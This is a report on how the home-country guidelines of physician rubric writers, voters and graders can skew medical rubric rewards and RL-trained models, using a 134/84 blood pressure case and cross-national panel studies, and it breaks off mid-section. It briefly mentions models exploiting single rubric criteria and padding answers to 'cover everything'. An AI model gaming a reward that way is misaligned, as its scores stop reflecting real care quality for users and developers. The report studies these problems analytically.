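# National skew in physician-written medical rubrics: how the rater pool sets a default clinical guideline, and how to detect it

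## Rubric rewards, physician pools and guidelines that differ by country

Developers of medical AI systems often use rubrics to score free-text answers to health questions. A rubric is a list of criteria, written by physicians and each assigned points, that a grader uses to check one answer to one case. Developers can use the scores to compare models or to train a model to give high-scoring answers. Either way, the physicians' idea of good care becomes the standard, and physicians practise under national guidelines that sometimes differ. When a user mentions no country, the rubric still rewards some answer over others, and that answer may be the one most of the physicians would give in their own countries.

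### Rubrics, scores and rewards

A criterion is one line of a rubric. It describes something that an answer might contain, with positive points for desirable content and negative points for errors and dangerous advice. The grader marks each line as met or not met. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the usual formula:

**case score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points in the rubric**

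The negative lines count only in the numerator, so a faultless answer scores 1 and a bad one can fall below 0. A model's overall score is the mean over all cases, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Individual case scores are not clipped.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation page for a public implementation of one such test, gives an example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is afraid of needles and asks what she should know about starting insulin. An answer earns points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin (5), giving safety monitoring instructions (7), addressing the fear of needles (6) and telling her to consult a professional about doses (4). It loses points for inventing clinical information (8) and for an overly complex explanation (2). An answer that meets all four positive criteria and avoids both penalties earns 22 of 22 points, a score of 1. If it also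 invented clinical information, it would earn 14 of 22, or 0.64.

A rubric reward is this score used as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Repeated over many prompts, this shifts what the model says by default. A rubric written for testing can be used this way unchanged. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) packages 30 medical benchmarks as software environments with reward functions, and marks the eight that have separate training and test data as ready for training. HealthBench, the benchmark in the insulin example, is among the 30. Turning its test score into a reward therefore takes little technical work, though this is not evidence that any particular company has trained on HealthBench.

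### HealthBench as the standard example

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known rubric benchmark in medicine, and much of the later work borrows its format. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Most of the conversations came from language models rather than real patients.

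A language model, rather than a physician, grades each new answer. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as this LLM grader. It judges each criterion separately, using the conversation and the answer to decide whether the answer meets that criterion. It is not asked whether the criterion is right for the patient's country.

Most criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's grading method on 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It reports that 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria involved were physician-written, each written for a single conversation. The other 6,152 were consensus criteria, standard lines that recur across many conversations. About 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid.

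HealthBench also sorts its criteria by the quality they test. According to Inspect Evals, 39% concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and the rest cover context awareness, communication and following instructions. Differences in national practice tend to show up in the completeness and accuracy criteria. When Hisada and colleagues adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, over 80% of the criteria that needed specifically Japanese content fell under those two headings. HealthBench does test whether a model adapts to different health systems and resources, in a "global health" theme that contains 1,097 of its 5,000 conversations.

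*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports how closely such criteria follow guidelines in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark built on real clinicians' chats. A language model searched guideline texts for support, with manual checks afterwards. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) matched a verbatim passage in an authoritative guideline, and 28 contradicted the guideline. To allow for errors in the procedure, the paper claims a more conservative 86%. This suggests that the criteria are of good quality, but a criterion can match one country's guideline word for word and still contradict another's.

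### Writing, voting and grading

The rater pool is all the physicians who write criteria, vote on them or grade answers for one project. A physician may do more than one of these jobs, and national habits can enter through each in a different way.

Rubric writers choose which facts deserve points, how many points each is worth, and which statements count as errors. If a writer has one country's threshold in mind, it enters the rubric through these choices.

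Voters decide whether a proposed criterion stands. In the Japanese project, one specialist settled the text of each rubric, and two other physicians then rated every line as acceptable or in need of a fix. Both approved 93.6% of the lines, and their raw agreement was 93.7%. Nearly all of the agreement was therefore shared approval, and the two reviewers hardly ever raised the same objection to the same line. The choice of reviewers may therefore have a large effect on which doubts come up at all.

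Graders take the criteria as given and judge answers against them. HealthBench's released data include a large set of such judgments, which are used to check the LLM grader against physicians. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), 186 of the 262 physicians made 60,896 met-or-not-met judgments on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. These judgments cover only 34 consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands of criteria that each apply to a single conversation. An auditor who wants to know how physicians from different countries would grade answers on those criteria has to collect new data.

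How far graders can apply their own standards depends on the criterion's wording. If a criterion reads "states that the patient has stage 1 hypertension", a British physician who disagrees with that diagnosis should still mark it as met when the answer contains the statement. But a grader has to supply the standard for a criterion like "gives appropriate advice about the blood pressure reading", and will probably use a familiar one.

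### Clinical guidelines and the reading of 134/84

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for diagnosing and treating a condition, which a professional society or public agency writes after reviewing the evidence. A typical example is the current US guideline on high blood pressure, from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology (AHA/ACC). The AHA/ACC *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature search that ran from December 2023 to June 2024, and a writing committee whose members must abstain from votes related to their ties to industry. Each recommendation has a class that shows its strength. The corresponding UK body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), indicates strength through its choice of verb, saying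 that clinicians should "offer" one treatment and only "consider" another.

A physician's home guideline is the one they follow in the country where they practise. Suppose an adult writes to a chatbot without naming a country and reports a clinic blood pressure of 134/84, which repeat readings confirm. The systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, is 134 millimetres of mercury, and the diastolic pressure, between beats, is 84. The choice of home guideline can determine whether this person counts as having hypertension.

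Jones and colleagues set the American threshold for hypertension at 130/80, unchanged since 2017, as the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) confirms. NICE requires a clinic reading of 140/90 or higher, then an average of at least 135/85 from a portable monitor or home readings. Europe has two guidelines. The European Society of Cardiology's *Key take aways* (2024) keeps the threshold at 140/90 and adds a new category below it, while the European Society of Hypertension retains an older set of category names. *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru*, a survey study, lists the latter society's cut-offs and uses the higher category when the two numbers fall into different ones. For Japan, *Population attributable fraction of all-cause mortality due to non-normal blood pressure*,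 a cohort study, lists the 2019 classes of the Japanese Society of Hypertension, which issued a newer guideline in 2025.

| Body | Name for 134/84 | Hypertension starts at (clinic reading) |
|---|---|---|
| AHA/ACC (US, 2025) | Stage 1 hypertension | 130/80 |
| NICE (UK) | Raised at most, not hypertension | 140/90, with confirmation outside the clinic |
| European Society of Cardiology (2024) | Elevated blood pressure | 140/90 |
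| European Society of Hypertension (2023) | High-normal | 140/90 |
| Japanese Society of Hypertension (2019) | Elevated blood pressure | 140/90 |

A person with a blood pressure of 134/84 therefore has hypertension under the American classification but not under the other four. Even the word "elevated" can mislead, because in the American scheme it means a systolic pressure of 120 to 129 with a diastolic below 80, and 134/84 is above that range.

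The recommended treatment can differ as well as the label. For an otherwise healthy adult at low cardiovascular risk, Jones and colleagues recommend three to six months of lifestyle changes, such as diet and exercise, and then medication if the average is still 130/80 or higher. NICE recommends advice on healthy living and a new measurement within five years, possibly sooner. If the reading is unchanged after a year, only the American patient would have a recommendation for daily tablets.

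A commentary from the European Renal Association on the 2025 AHA/ACC guideline finds that the American and European documents mostly agree on who should receive drugs, and differ mainly in how they name the categories and treat people at lower risk. British practice differs more. For an adult with type 2 diabetes and a blood pressure of 134/84, Jones and colleagues recommend starting medication immediately. NICE, which applies its ordinary diagnostic threshold to people with diabetes too, recommends lifestyle advice and a yearly measurement.

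### Why competent bodies disagree

These committees have all considered the trials, but no natural threshold separates normal from high blood pressure. The *2024 Thai guidelines on the treatment of hypertension* describe a continuous relationship between blood pressure and the risk of heart disease, kidney disease and death, starting from a little above 115/75. Each committee has to choose a cutoff, and the choice depends partly on questions that trials do not settle.

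One reason guidelines differ between countries is the local burden of disease. The Thai committee kept the threshold for hypertension at 140/90 but renamed the range from 130/80 up to that threshold "BP at risk", citing studies in which cardiovascular risk in Asian populations rose even below 140/90. Committees also differ in how they weigh the harm of treatment against the harm of waiting. *The "Lower Is Better" Debate in Hypertension Management*, a review of the American and European positions, reports that the European Society of Cardiology permits looser targets for frail patients and people aged 85 or older, putting their safety ahead of the largest theoretical benefit. The American committee sets a more uniform target of below 130/80, though it also makes exceptions, for instance for people with a short life expectancy.

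Health systems differ as well. *Shifting Thresholds*, a study of who qualifies for drugs under the American rules, concludes that treatment will vary with "health-system philosophy" even among patients with the same risk. It notes that many American adults with stage 1 hypertension would start with lifestyle changes alone in Europe. Cost is part of this. NICE tells clinicians to prescribe non-proprietary drugs where appropriate and to minimise cost, and it calls for urine and blood tests, an eye examination and an electrocardiogram with every diagnosis. Many more people would need these tests if the threshold were 130/80. It is hard to say how much this influenced the choice of 140/90.

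National differences also affect criteria unrelated to blood pressure. Hisada and colleagues had to change a criterion about bridging, the use of a second anticoagulant to cover a patient whose warfarin treatment is interrupted. The original named enoxaparin, a low-molecular-weight heparin, and the Japanese version names unfractionated heparin. In another of their cases, which began as a conversation in Brazilian Portuguese about acute chest pain, the translated rubric penalised any answer that didn't advise taking aspirin and required Brazilian emergency numbers. One answer that told the user to call 119, the Japanese emergency number, scored 0.51 on this rubric and 0.84 on the version that Japanese physicians had revised. The choice of heparin is a clinical recommendation rather than a local fact like an emergency number, and it is easier to miss because nothing in the sentence looks foreign.

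A divergent case is one on which two national guidelines recommend different things, such as the reading of 134/84. If the case names no country, the default guideline is the one whose answer scores highest. If the rubric gives 7 points for "identifies stage 1 hypertension" and nothing for the alternative, the default is American. If the 7 points instead go to "explains that the reading is below the threshold for hypertension", the default could be British, European or Japanese. One such line is weak evidence of national skew, which is a systematic advantage, across many divergent cases, for answers that follow one country's guidelines. The skew can come from the rubric or the grader.

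Rubric writers have two ways to avoid accidentally making one guideline the default. They can write conditional criteria that name the country or health system they apply to, such as "if the user is in the United States, identifies stage 1 hypertension". They can also localise the case and its rubric, rewriting both to fit another country's practice rather than only translating them. Localisation suits a developer who knows where the users live. For the person with a blood pressure of 134/84 and no stated country, only conditional criteria help.

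## How the pool's home guideline becomes the reward

In the case of the adult with a confirmed reading of 134/84 and no stated country, the rubric gives 7 points for "identifies stage 1 hypertension", which relies on the American threshold. If nobody asks where that threshold applies during recruitment, writing, voting, weighting, grading or training, this line can shape a model's answers worldwide without anyone having decided that the threshold should apply everywhere.

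The calculations below are illustrations made for this report, not published results. They assume that there are two guidelines, A and B, that a share p of the physicians in the rater pool follow A, and that every physician applies their home guideline when a case names no country. Real physicians are surely less consistent, so the results show the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Recruitment and writing

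Recruitment determines p, because a manager who recruits by specialty, language or availability also unintentionally sets the mix of home countries. In *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the technical report on its medical model, the Chinese company Baichuan says that language models drafted candidate criteria and its own clinical experts selected and adapted them for each case. Baichuan's hiring therefore determined p.

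The author then writes criteria for good care. "Identifies stage 1 hypertension" reads like a plain medical fact, and an American author has no particular reason to add "in the United States".

Suppose that one physician writes each rubric, gives full credit to the home advice and none to the other, and leaves no clue in the case about where he or she works. Advice A then earns p of the available credit on average, and B earns 1−p. If the model gives A in a share q of its answers, its average credit is:

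**qp + (1−q)(1−p)**

Whenever p is above one half, the expected reward rises with q, so even a bare majority of authors makes giving A in every such case the best policy. At p = 0.51, always giving A earns 0.51, while copying the pool's own 51–49 mix earns 0.5002. Noise could easily outweigh that difference in a real training run, but at p = 0.7, A earns 0.70 and the other answer earns 0.30.

Chance determines which author wrote each rubric, which makes this signal noisy but doesn't cancel the lean towards A. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a close parallel, in which models learn to recommend films from Reddit threads. The usual method rewards each list of films by comparing it with the titles that one randomly drawn replier named. The choice of replier explained 85% of the variance in the training signal. The paper proves that averaging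 over all the repliers leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the scale of the signal is fixed. By the same logic, a mixed pool of physicians would slow the model's learning without changing what it eventually learns.

The weakest assumption here is that cases contain no clues about the user's country. A user who writes "paracetamol" is probably not American, and a model could learn to follow the guideline for the user's likely country, which would be better than a single default.

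When language models generate rubrics from expert examples, one expert's choice of guideline can spread to many rubrics. Baichuan used language models to expand its experts' criteria into a larger set, and it trained a separate model to write new rubrics during training. To check that model, the team compared its rubrics with the experts' on 100 cases and found 92.7% consistency. But two criteria counted as consistent if they tested the same dimension, such as diagnostic accuracy. A criterion with a blood pressure threshold of 130/80 would therefore have matched one with a threshold of 140/90.

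Writing criteria from a guideline instead of from memory doesn't remove national skew, because someone still picks the guideline. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a project of Peking University People's Hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group, generated 1,691 criteria for 92 lung-cancer questions, based on the guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. The team was mostly Chinese, so counting its members' home countries would have wrongly suggested a Chinese default instead of an American one.

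### Voting

Many projects ask several physicians to approve each criterion. Voting helps remove individual mistakes, but it also removes valid criteria based on guidelines that only a minority of the physicians follow.

Suppose that three physicians are drawn at random from the pool and each votes for their own home guideline. Under majority rule, the panel chooses between A's version of a rubric line and B's. Under unanimity, the panel keeps a line only if all three physicians follow the same guideline.

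| Share of pool following A | A wins, majority of three | A wins, majority of five | Divergent lines dropped, unanimity of three | Surviving lines that follow A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 52% | 75% | 53% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 63% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 27% | over 99% |

At p = 0.7, A accounts for 70% of the authors but 78% of the decisions with three voters and 84% with five. Adding voters increases the skew unless it also changes the mix of authors.

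If all three physicians must agree, about 63 of 100 divergent lines at p = 0.7 disappear, 34 follow guideline A and 3 follow guideline B. Dropping most of the disputed points is arguably fairer to patients under guideline B than a majority vote would be. But almost all the remaining divergent lines follow A, and each has the approval of three physicians. Someone who reads only the finished rubric can't see the 63 lines that were dropped.

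Real voters are often more lenient than this, as the two reviewers in the Japanese project were. If voters approve anything that seems reasonable, voting changes little and the outcome depends on the mix of writers.

The question voters are asked also matters. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains a medical model on rubrics built by consensus, had two experts review a sample of its criteria, and both rated 99.3% of them clinically relevant. A criterion that classes a reading of 134/84 as stage 1 hypertension would probably pass a relevance check in both London and Boston, although only the guideline used in Boston agrees with it.

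### Weights and penalties

A physician's nationality can also affect how many points a criterion gets, even when its wording is neutral. Baichuan's experts gave each criterion a whole number of points from −10 to 10. Two physicians who would both approve the criterion "recommends a follow-up appointment within months" may still score it differently. One who would soon start tablets at a blood pressure of 134/84 may give it 8 points, while one who would measure again in a few years may give it 2.

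Penalties affect whether a model can escape the problem by giving both countries' advice. Suppose that each author awards w points for the home advice and deducts v points for the foreign advice. An answer with A alone earns w from the authors who follow A and loses v with the others, so its average is pw − (1−p)v. An answer with both pieces of advice earns w − v from everyone. Giving both is better only if:

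**v/w < (1−p)/p**

At p = 0.7 the limit is 0.43, so if the home advice earns 7 points, the two strategies tie at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 2, giving both earns 5 points on average and giving A alone earns 4.3. At a penalty of 4, giving both earns 3 and giving A alone earns 3.7. A moderate penalty for what the author regards as an error is therefore enough to make the one-sided answer score higher on average.

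At p = 0.7, avoiding the subject altogether would be best only if the penalty exceeded 2.33 times the credit. For a 7-point line, that is over 16 points, more than Baichuan's scale allows.

The calculation assumes that a grader applies the penalty even when the answer says which country each piece of advice belongs to. A careful grader might not, and then including both pieces of advice would lose no points. Rubric training does create pressure to include everything. *Baichuan-M2* reports that the model's answers tended to "cover everything", and the team added a bonus for shorter answers once quality was high enough. But rubrics also deduct points for unwanted content, which counters that pressure.

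The model could also ask the user which country they live in. Many clinicians would consider that the best reply, but it earns points only if the rubric includes a criterion for asking.

### Grading

Graders can't correct a specific criterion, such as the one on stage 1 hypertension, so their own national standards matter mainly where a criterion is vague.

HealthBench's released judgments give some idea of how much physicians differ at this step. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. The 2.4% measures whether some physicians are stricter than others overall, so it doesn't show that nationality hardly matters. A physician with a different home guideline may be no stricter overall, and would differ from colleagues only on cases where the guidelines diverge.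 That difference falls into the 81.8% of the variance that neither the physician nor the criterion explained, mixed with all other case-specific variation. The released data identify the physicians only by anonymous codes, so nobody outside the project can separate out the national part.

One of their results suggests that an unstated country could affect disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in cases that lacked context or had ambiguous wording as in cases without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A missing country is one kind of missing context, though the analysis didn't test it separately.

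An LLM grader may add a national bias of its own, which only a separate comparison can measure.

### Training

In most published medical runs, the score becomes a training signal through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the others in the group. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, applied this to HealthBench with the standard formula:

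**advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the rubric for the 134/84 case has 20 positive points, and eight answers all earn the same 13 points but differ on the 7-point hypertension line. Four give the American diagnosis and score 20/20, or 1.00. The other four give the British interpretation and score 13/20, or 0.65. The mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.175, so the American answers get an advantage of +1 and the British answers get −1.

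If the line were worth 1 point instead of 7, the scores would be 1.00 and 0.95, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.025, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap and leaves only its sign. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point about groups of two. Giving a disputed line few points therefore limits its influence less than one might expect.

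This exact result holds only if the eight answers tie on every other criterion, which they usually don't. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 answers to each HealthBench prompt from a small model and found an average score variance of 0.10 within a group. If the other criteria added that much variance to the 134/84 case, independently of the guideline, the average advantage would be about ±0.48 for the 7-point line and ±0.08 for the 1-point line. The weight would then matter again, although both lines would still push towards the American answer.

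Some algorithms skip the division. *Baichuan-M2* only subtracts the group mean, which leaves advantages of ±0.175 for the 7-point line and ±0.025 for the 1-point line.

Training also depends on the answers the model already gives. If all eight answers give the same diagnosis, they score the same on the hypertension line, and the model learns nothing from it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such unanimous groups for right-or-wrong rewards. By its formula, if a model gives the American answer 90% of the time, all eight answers agree in 43% of groups. When just one answer in eight earns the credit, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A pool can therefore change a model's default fairly quickly, as long as the model sometimes gives the answer the pool prefers.

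As in the single-author calculation, an author who follows A gives A-answers an advantage of +1 in an evenly split group, and an author who follows B gives them −1. If a share p of authors follow A, the average push towards A is 2p−1, which is 0.02 at p = 0.51 and 0.4 at p = 0.7. The model moves towards the majority's guideline, and the size of the majority affects how fast it moves.

Hiding some rubric criteria at random during training would not, on average, change which guideline the reward favors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests this method as a way to stop models from exploiting single criteria. In its analysis, the method slows learning most where an advantage depends on one high-weight criterion, as in the 134/84 case, but on average it only rescales the advantage.

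### Medical models trained on rubric rewards

Several groups have trained models directly on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. Ye and colleagues used 4,000 of the 5,000 cases to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult cases, rose from 0.147 to 0.446, or to 0.500 when the model graded its own answers during training. The answers also grew longer and less readable. Lan and colleagues trained on a random 4,000 cases and tested on the remaining 1,000.

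In both projects, the test rubrics came from the same effort as the training rubrics. A model that had learned the pool's home guideline would score higher on the test, so the gains can't show whether either project's model learned it.

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed part of HealthBench's rubrics into 29 general criteria, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. This may remove national thresholds from the text, but it leaves more for the grader to supply. They warn that their criteria may "propagate or amplify implicit biases" in the original benchmark.

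Other training runs use rubrics that no physician wrote. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) used the heart-related part of that dataset to raise a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on heart-related HealthBench cases from 0.362 to 0.502. In such runs, any default guideline comes from GPT-4o and its source material. One independent clinician later judged 61% of the answers clinically acceptable, but with a single rater, p can only be 0 or 1.

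| Training run | Who wrote the criteria | How criteria count in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | HealthBench physicians | By their points |
| Lan and colleagues | HealthBench physicians | By their points, overall or for one quality at a time |
| Yang and colleagues | Researchers and experts, from HealthBench criteria | All equally |
| *Baichuan-M2* | Language models and company clinicians | By weights from −10 to 10 |
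| Ahmadi and colleagues | GPT-4o | By their points, after reshaping |

Researchers still use the method. *ConRub-Med* raised a small Qwen model's HealthBench Hard score by 32.68 points. *MetaRubric* (2026), which replaces the fixed judge with one that learns, beat ordinary GRPO in all 21 comparisons, some of them on HealthBench Hard's accuracy criteria.

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion "risks codifying regional biases", particularly where its criteria don't match guidelines in poorer countries. This is a warning about the mechanism described here, not a measurement of it.

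### When the pool's nationality stops mattering

The mechanism needs a divergent case, no stated country and unconditional criteria. If any of these is missing, it breaks down.

Some prompts show which country's guideline applies. *Baichuan-M2* reprints a HealthBench Hard prompt in which an obstetrics resident asks about insulin for a pregnant patient and cites the threshold of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. An American criterion is correct there, and a competent British rubric author would write much the same one. But naming a country helps only if the rubric author knows its guideline. An author who has never practised in Kenya may still write American criteria for a Kenyan user.

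Conditional criteria work even when the user's country is unknown. If one line rewards "says that this is stage 1 hypertension under the American guideline" and another rewards "says that it is below the British threshold", an answer that makes both statements earns both credits. Its reward then doesn't depend on the share p, as long as the two lines carry equal points and neither statement triggers a penalty.

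When the guidelines agree, p has no effect. In an example from Ahmadi and colleagues, the question is what to do when someone has chest pain, and the rubric gives 2 points for advising immediate emergency evaluation. A pool from any country would probably reward that advice.

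## Whether a panel's nationality changes what it calls correct care

The calculations about pool majorities assumed that physicians apply their home guideline whenever a case names no country. Health researchers have been testing something close to this since the 1980s by giving identical cases to physicians in different countries. How much the physicians' judgments differ by country depends heavily on the topic. American and British panels disagreed sharply about heart procedures, while American and Swiss panels largely agreed about endoscopy. British and Norwegian family doctors asked for very different tests but prescribed antibiotics about equally often.

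### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

The panel comparisons use a method that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed in the mid-1980s. They wanted to measure how many patients undergo procedures they don't need, and later how many miss procedures they do need. Clinical trials alone can't settle who needs a procedure, because they rarely cover the full range of patients doctors see. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the steps.

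Researchers first review the literature so all the panellists work from the same evidence. Meanwhile, clinicians draw up a list of indications, which are detailed descriptions of patients who might have the procedure. For example, one indication describes a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 indications to over 3,000. A separate document defines every term, partly because doctors in different countries may mean different things by "high surgical risk".

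A panel then rates each indication from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. The earliest panels had 9 members, and the manual recommends 7 to 15. Panellists use their own clinical judgement and ignore cost. They are supposed to imagine an average patient who sees an average physician in an average hospital.

In the first round, the panellists rate the list at home without contacting each other. In the second, they meet for a day or two, see how the group's ratings were distributed, discuss the disagreements and rate everything again. Nobody presses them to reach a consensus. According to *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, agreement increased between the rounds although most ratings stayed the same, and many unclear verdicts became definite.

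An indication with a median rating of 1–3 is classed as inappropriate, 4–6 as uncertain and 7–9 as appropriate. If the panel is polarised, or its ratings are spread across the whole scale, the indication is classed as uncertain whatever the median. Researchers still use these bands, for example in *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data*, where a German panel rated possible measures of wasteful care.

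Replacing one panellist can change a panel's median rating. Suppose that five of nine panellists rate an indication 5 and the other four rate it 8. The median is 5, so the procedure counts as uncertain. If someone who would rate it 8 replaces one of the five, the median becomes 8 and the procedure counts as appropriate. Fitch and colleagues describe similar cases from a 1996 Spanish panel on coronary procedures, which met again to review 90 possible inconsistencies among some 2,000 indications. They report that most were borderline, and that a small shift by one or two panellists would have changed the verdict.

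### American and British panels on heart procedures

The best-known comparison is by Brook, Kosecoff and colleagues (1988), in *Diagnosis and Treatment of Coronary Disease*. They asked one panel of doctors in the United States and one in the United Kingdom to rate the same indications for coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) and bypass surgery (which routes blood around a blocked artery). They then applied both sets of ratings to patients who had already had these procedures.

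| Procedures already performed | Inappropriate by the US panel's ratings | Inappropriate by the UK panel's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Angiography, first group of patients | 17% | 42% |
| Angiography, second group of patients | 27% | 60% |
| Bypass surgery | 13% | 35% |

The patients were the same in each row, so only the choice of panel could change the verdict. Between 2.2 and 2.7 times as many procedures were inappropriate under the British ratings.

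The two panels still tended to put the indications in the same order, from least to most appropriate. They differed mainly on where to set the threshold, as the American and British hypertension guidelines do. The British doctors also gave more weight to the patient's symptoms and to how much medical treatment the patient had received. This suggests that a rubric criterion such as "recommends angiography" is more exposed to national differences than one based only on which of two patients needs it more urgently.

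The American panellists agreed with each other more than the British panellists did. If both panels had been reviewing rubrics, the American one would have looked more reliable, even though British doctors rejected its standard for many patients. High agreement within one country's panel doesn't show that its standard holds elsewhere.

Both panels had instructions to ignore cost and consider only the possible benefit to the patient. Scarcity may still have shaped what the British doctors regarded as beneficial, since they worked in a system that performed far fewer heart procedures. Robert Brook told a US Senate committee in 1999 that the British rate was one-seventh of the American one. The study can't separate the influence of scarcity from the doctors' views about benefit.

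Doctors' practice can also differ from their standards. *The Appropriateness of the Use of Cardiovascular Procedures* (Bernstein, Kosecoff and colleagues, 1993) reviewed the records of 320 angiography patients and 319 bypass patients treated in the Trent region of England in 1987 and 1988. A substantial proportion of the procedures were less than appropriate by American and by British standards. British doctors did fewer procedures than American doctors, but they still chose some patients whom a British panel would not have chosen. A rubric written by British physicians would therefore reflect what they think care should be, which isn't necessarily what British hospitals do.

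### A Swiss comparison with little difference

*Appropriateness of Upper Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Vader, Burnand and colleagues, 1997) compared Swiss and American panels' judgments of when to examine the gullet and stomach with a camera. It concluded that panels in different countries produce similar standards when they use the same method, which is a counterexample to the idea that nationality always matters.

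Swiss and American doctors may have already agreed about endoscopy in the 1990s. Or the method may have brought the panels together, since panellists who have read the same evidence and share definitions have less room to differ. But Brook and colleagues' panels also rated a common list of detailed indications and still ended up far apart, so a structured method isn't enough to guarantee agreement. I would therefore put more weight on the first explanation.

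Some of the variation between countries may also be chance. Fitch and colleagues describe an American study that randomly assigned experts to three parallel panels for each of two procedures. Reliability was good for coronary revascularisation (bypass surgery and the widening of arteries with a balloon) but less than adequate for hysterectomy, where the evidence was weaker. Panels in the same country can therefore disagree, and if a study uses only one panel per country, some of that disagreement will appear as a national difference. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the bypass figures of 13% and 35%, because the parallel panels agreed well on coronary revascularisation, which includes bypass. But those panels came a decade later, when more evidence was available.

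### One filmed patient, 384 doctors

Expert panels are small and made up of unusual doctors, but *Country differences in the diagnosis and management of coronary heart disease* (von dem Knesebeck, Bönte and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on 384 randomly selected primary care doctors. Massachusetts, parts of England and the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia each supplied 128, all trained in the country where they worked. Each doctor watched one film of an actor playing a patient with chest pressure that got worse with exertion and better with rest. The script stayed the same while the patient's age, sex and social status varied in a balanced way, so these characteristics can't explain the differences between countries.

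| What the doctor would do | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name coronary heart disease as a possible diagnosis | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| Order a test for it | 89% | 80% | 39% |
| Prescribe suitable heart medication before any test results | 67% | 48% | 17% |
| Refer the patient to a cardiologist or specialist facility | 10% | 31% | 19% |
| Advise the patient about smoking | 32% | 55% | 9% |
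| Advise the patient about diet | 55% | 53% | 51% |

American and British doctors were fairly close on diagnosis and tests. On average, American doctors would order 3.2 tests for heart disease and British doctors 3.5. The gaps were larger for medication (19 percentage points), referral (21) and smoking advice (23). The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of about 14.5 points, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

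Germany stands out, with 0.9 tests per doctor and far fewer prescriptions. This is also the least secure part of the result. The German doctors watched a dubbed version of the American films about three years after the others, and fewer of them found the patient typical (81%, against 91% in the other countries). A routine consultation lasted 5.5 minutes in Germany, 10 in the UK and 18 in the US, but German doctors wanted to see the patient again after 5.7 days, about half as long as the others would wait. A German doctor who ordered no tests at the first visit may have planned to order them at the second. The researchers think the organisation and financing of care are the most important causes.

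*Development and implementation of a treatment pathway to reduce coronary angiograms* reports that Germany performs considerably more angiograms than comparable countries, with four- to fivefold differences between German regions. The results above, taken alone, might suggest instead that German medicine is restrained about cardiac investigation. A physician's nationality is therefore a poor guide to whether their criteria will favor more or less investigation. A German family doctor and a hospital cardiologist may lean in opposite directions, as may cardiologists in two German regions.

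### British and Norwegian doctors since 2023

All these studies are old, and treatment of heart disease has changed a great deal since. A much newer experiment on infections produced both a large national difference and a null result. Nurek, Hay and colleagues (2026), in *Is C-reactive protein the answer to antibiotics over-prescribing in primary care?*, gave four written cases to 101 general practitioners in the UK and 101 in Norway during 2023 and 2024. Two patients had respiratory infections, one had possible appendicitis, and one was a child with a possible urinary infection.

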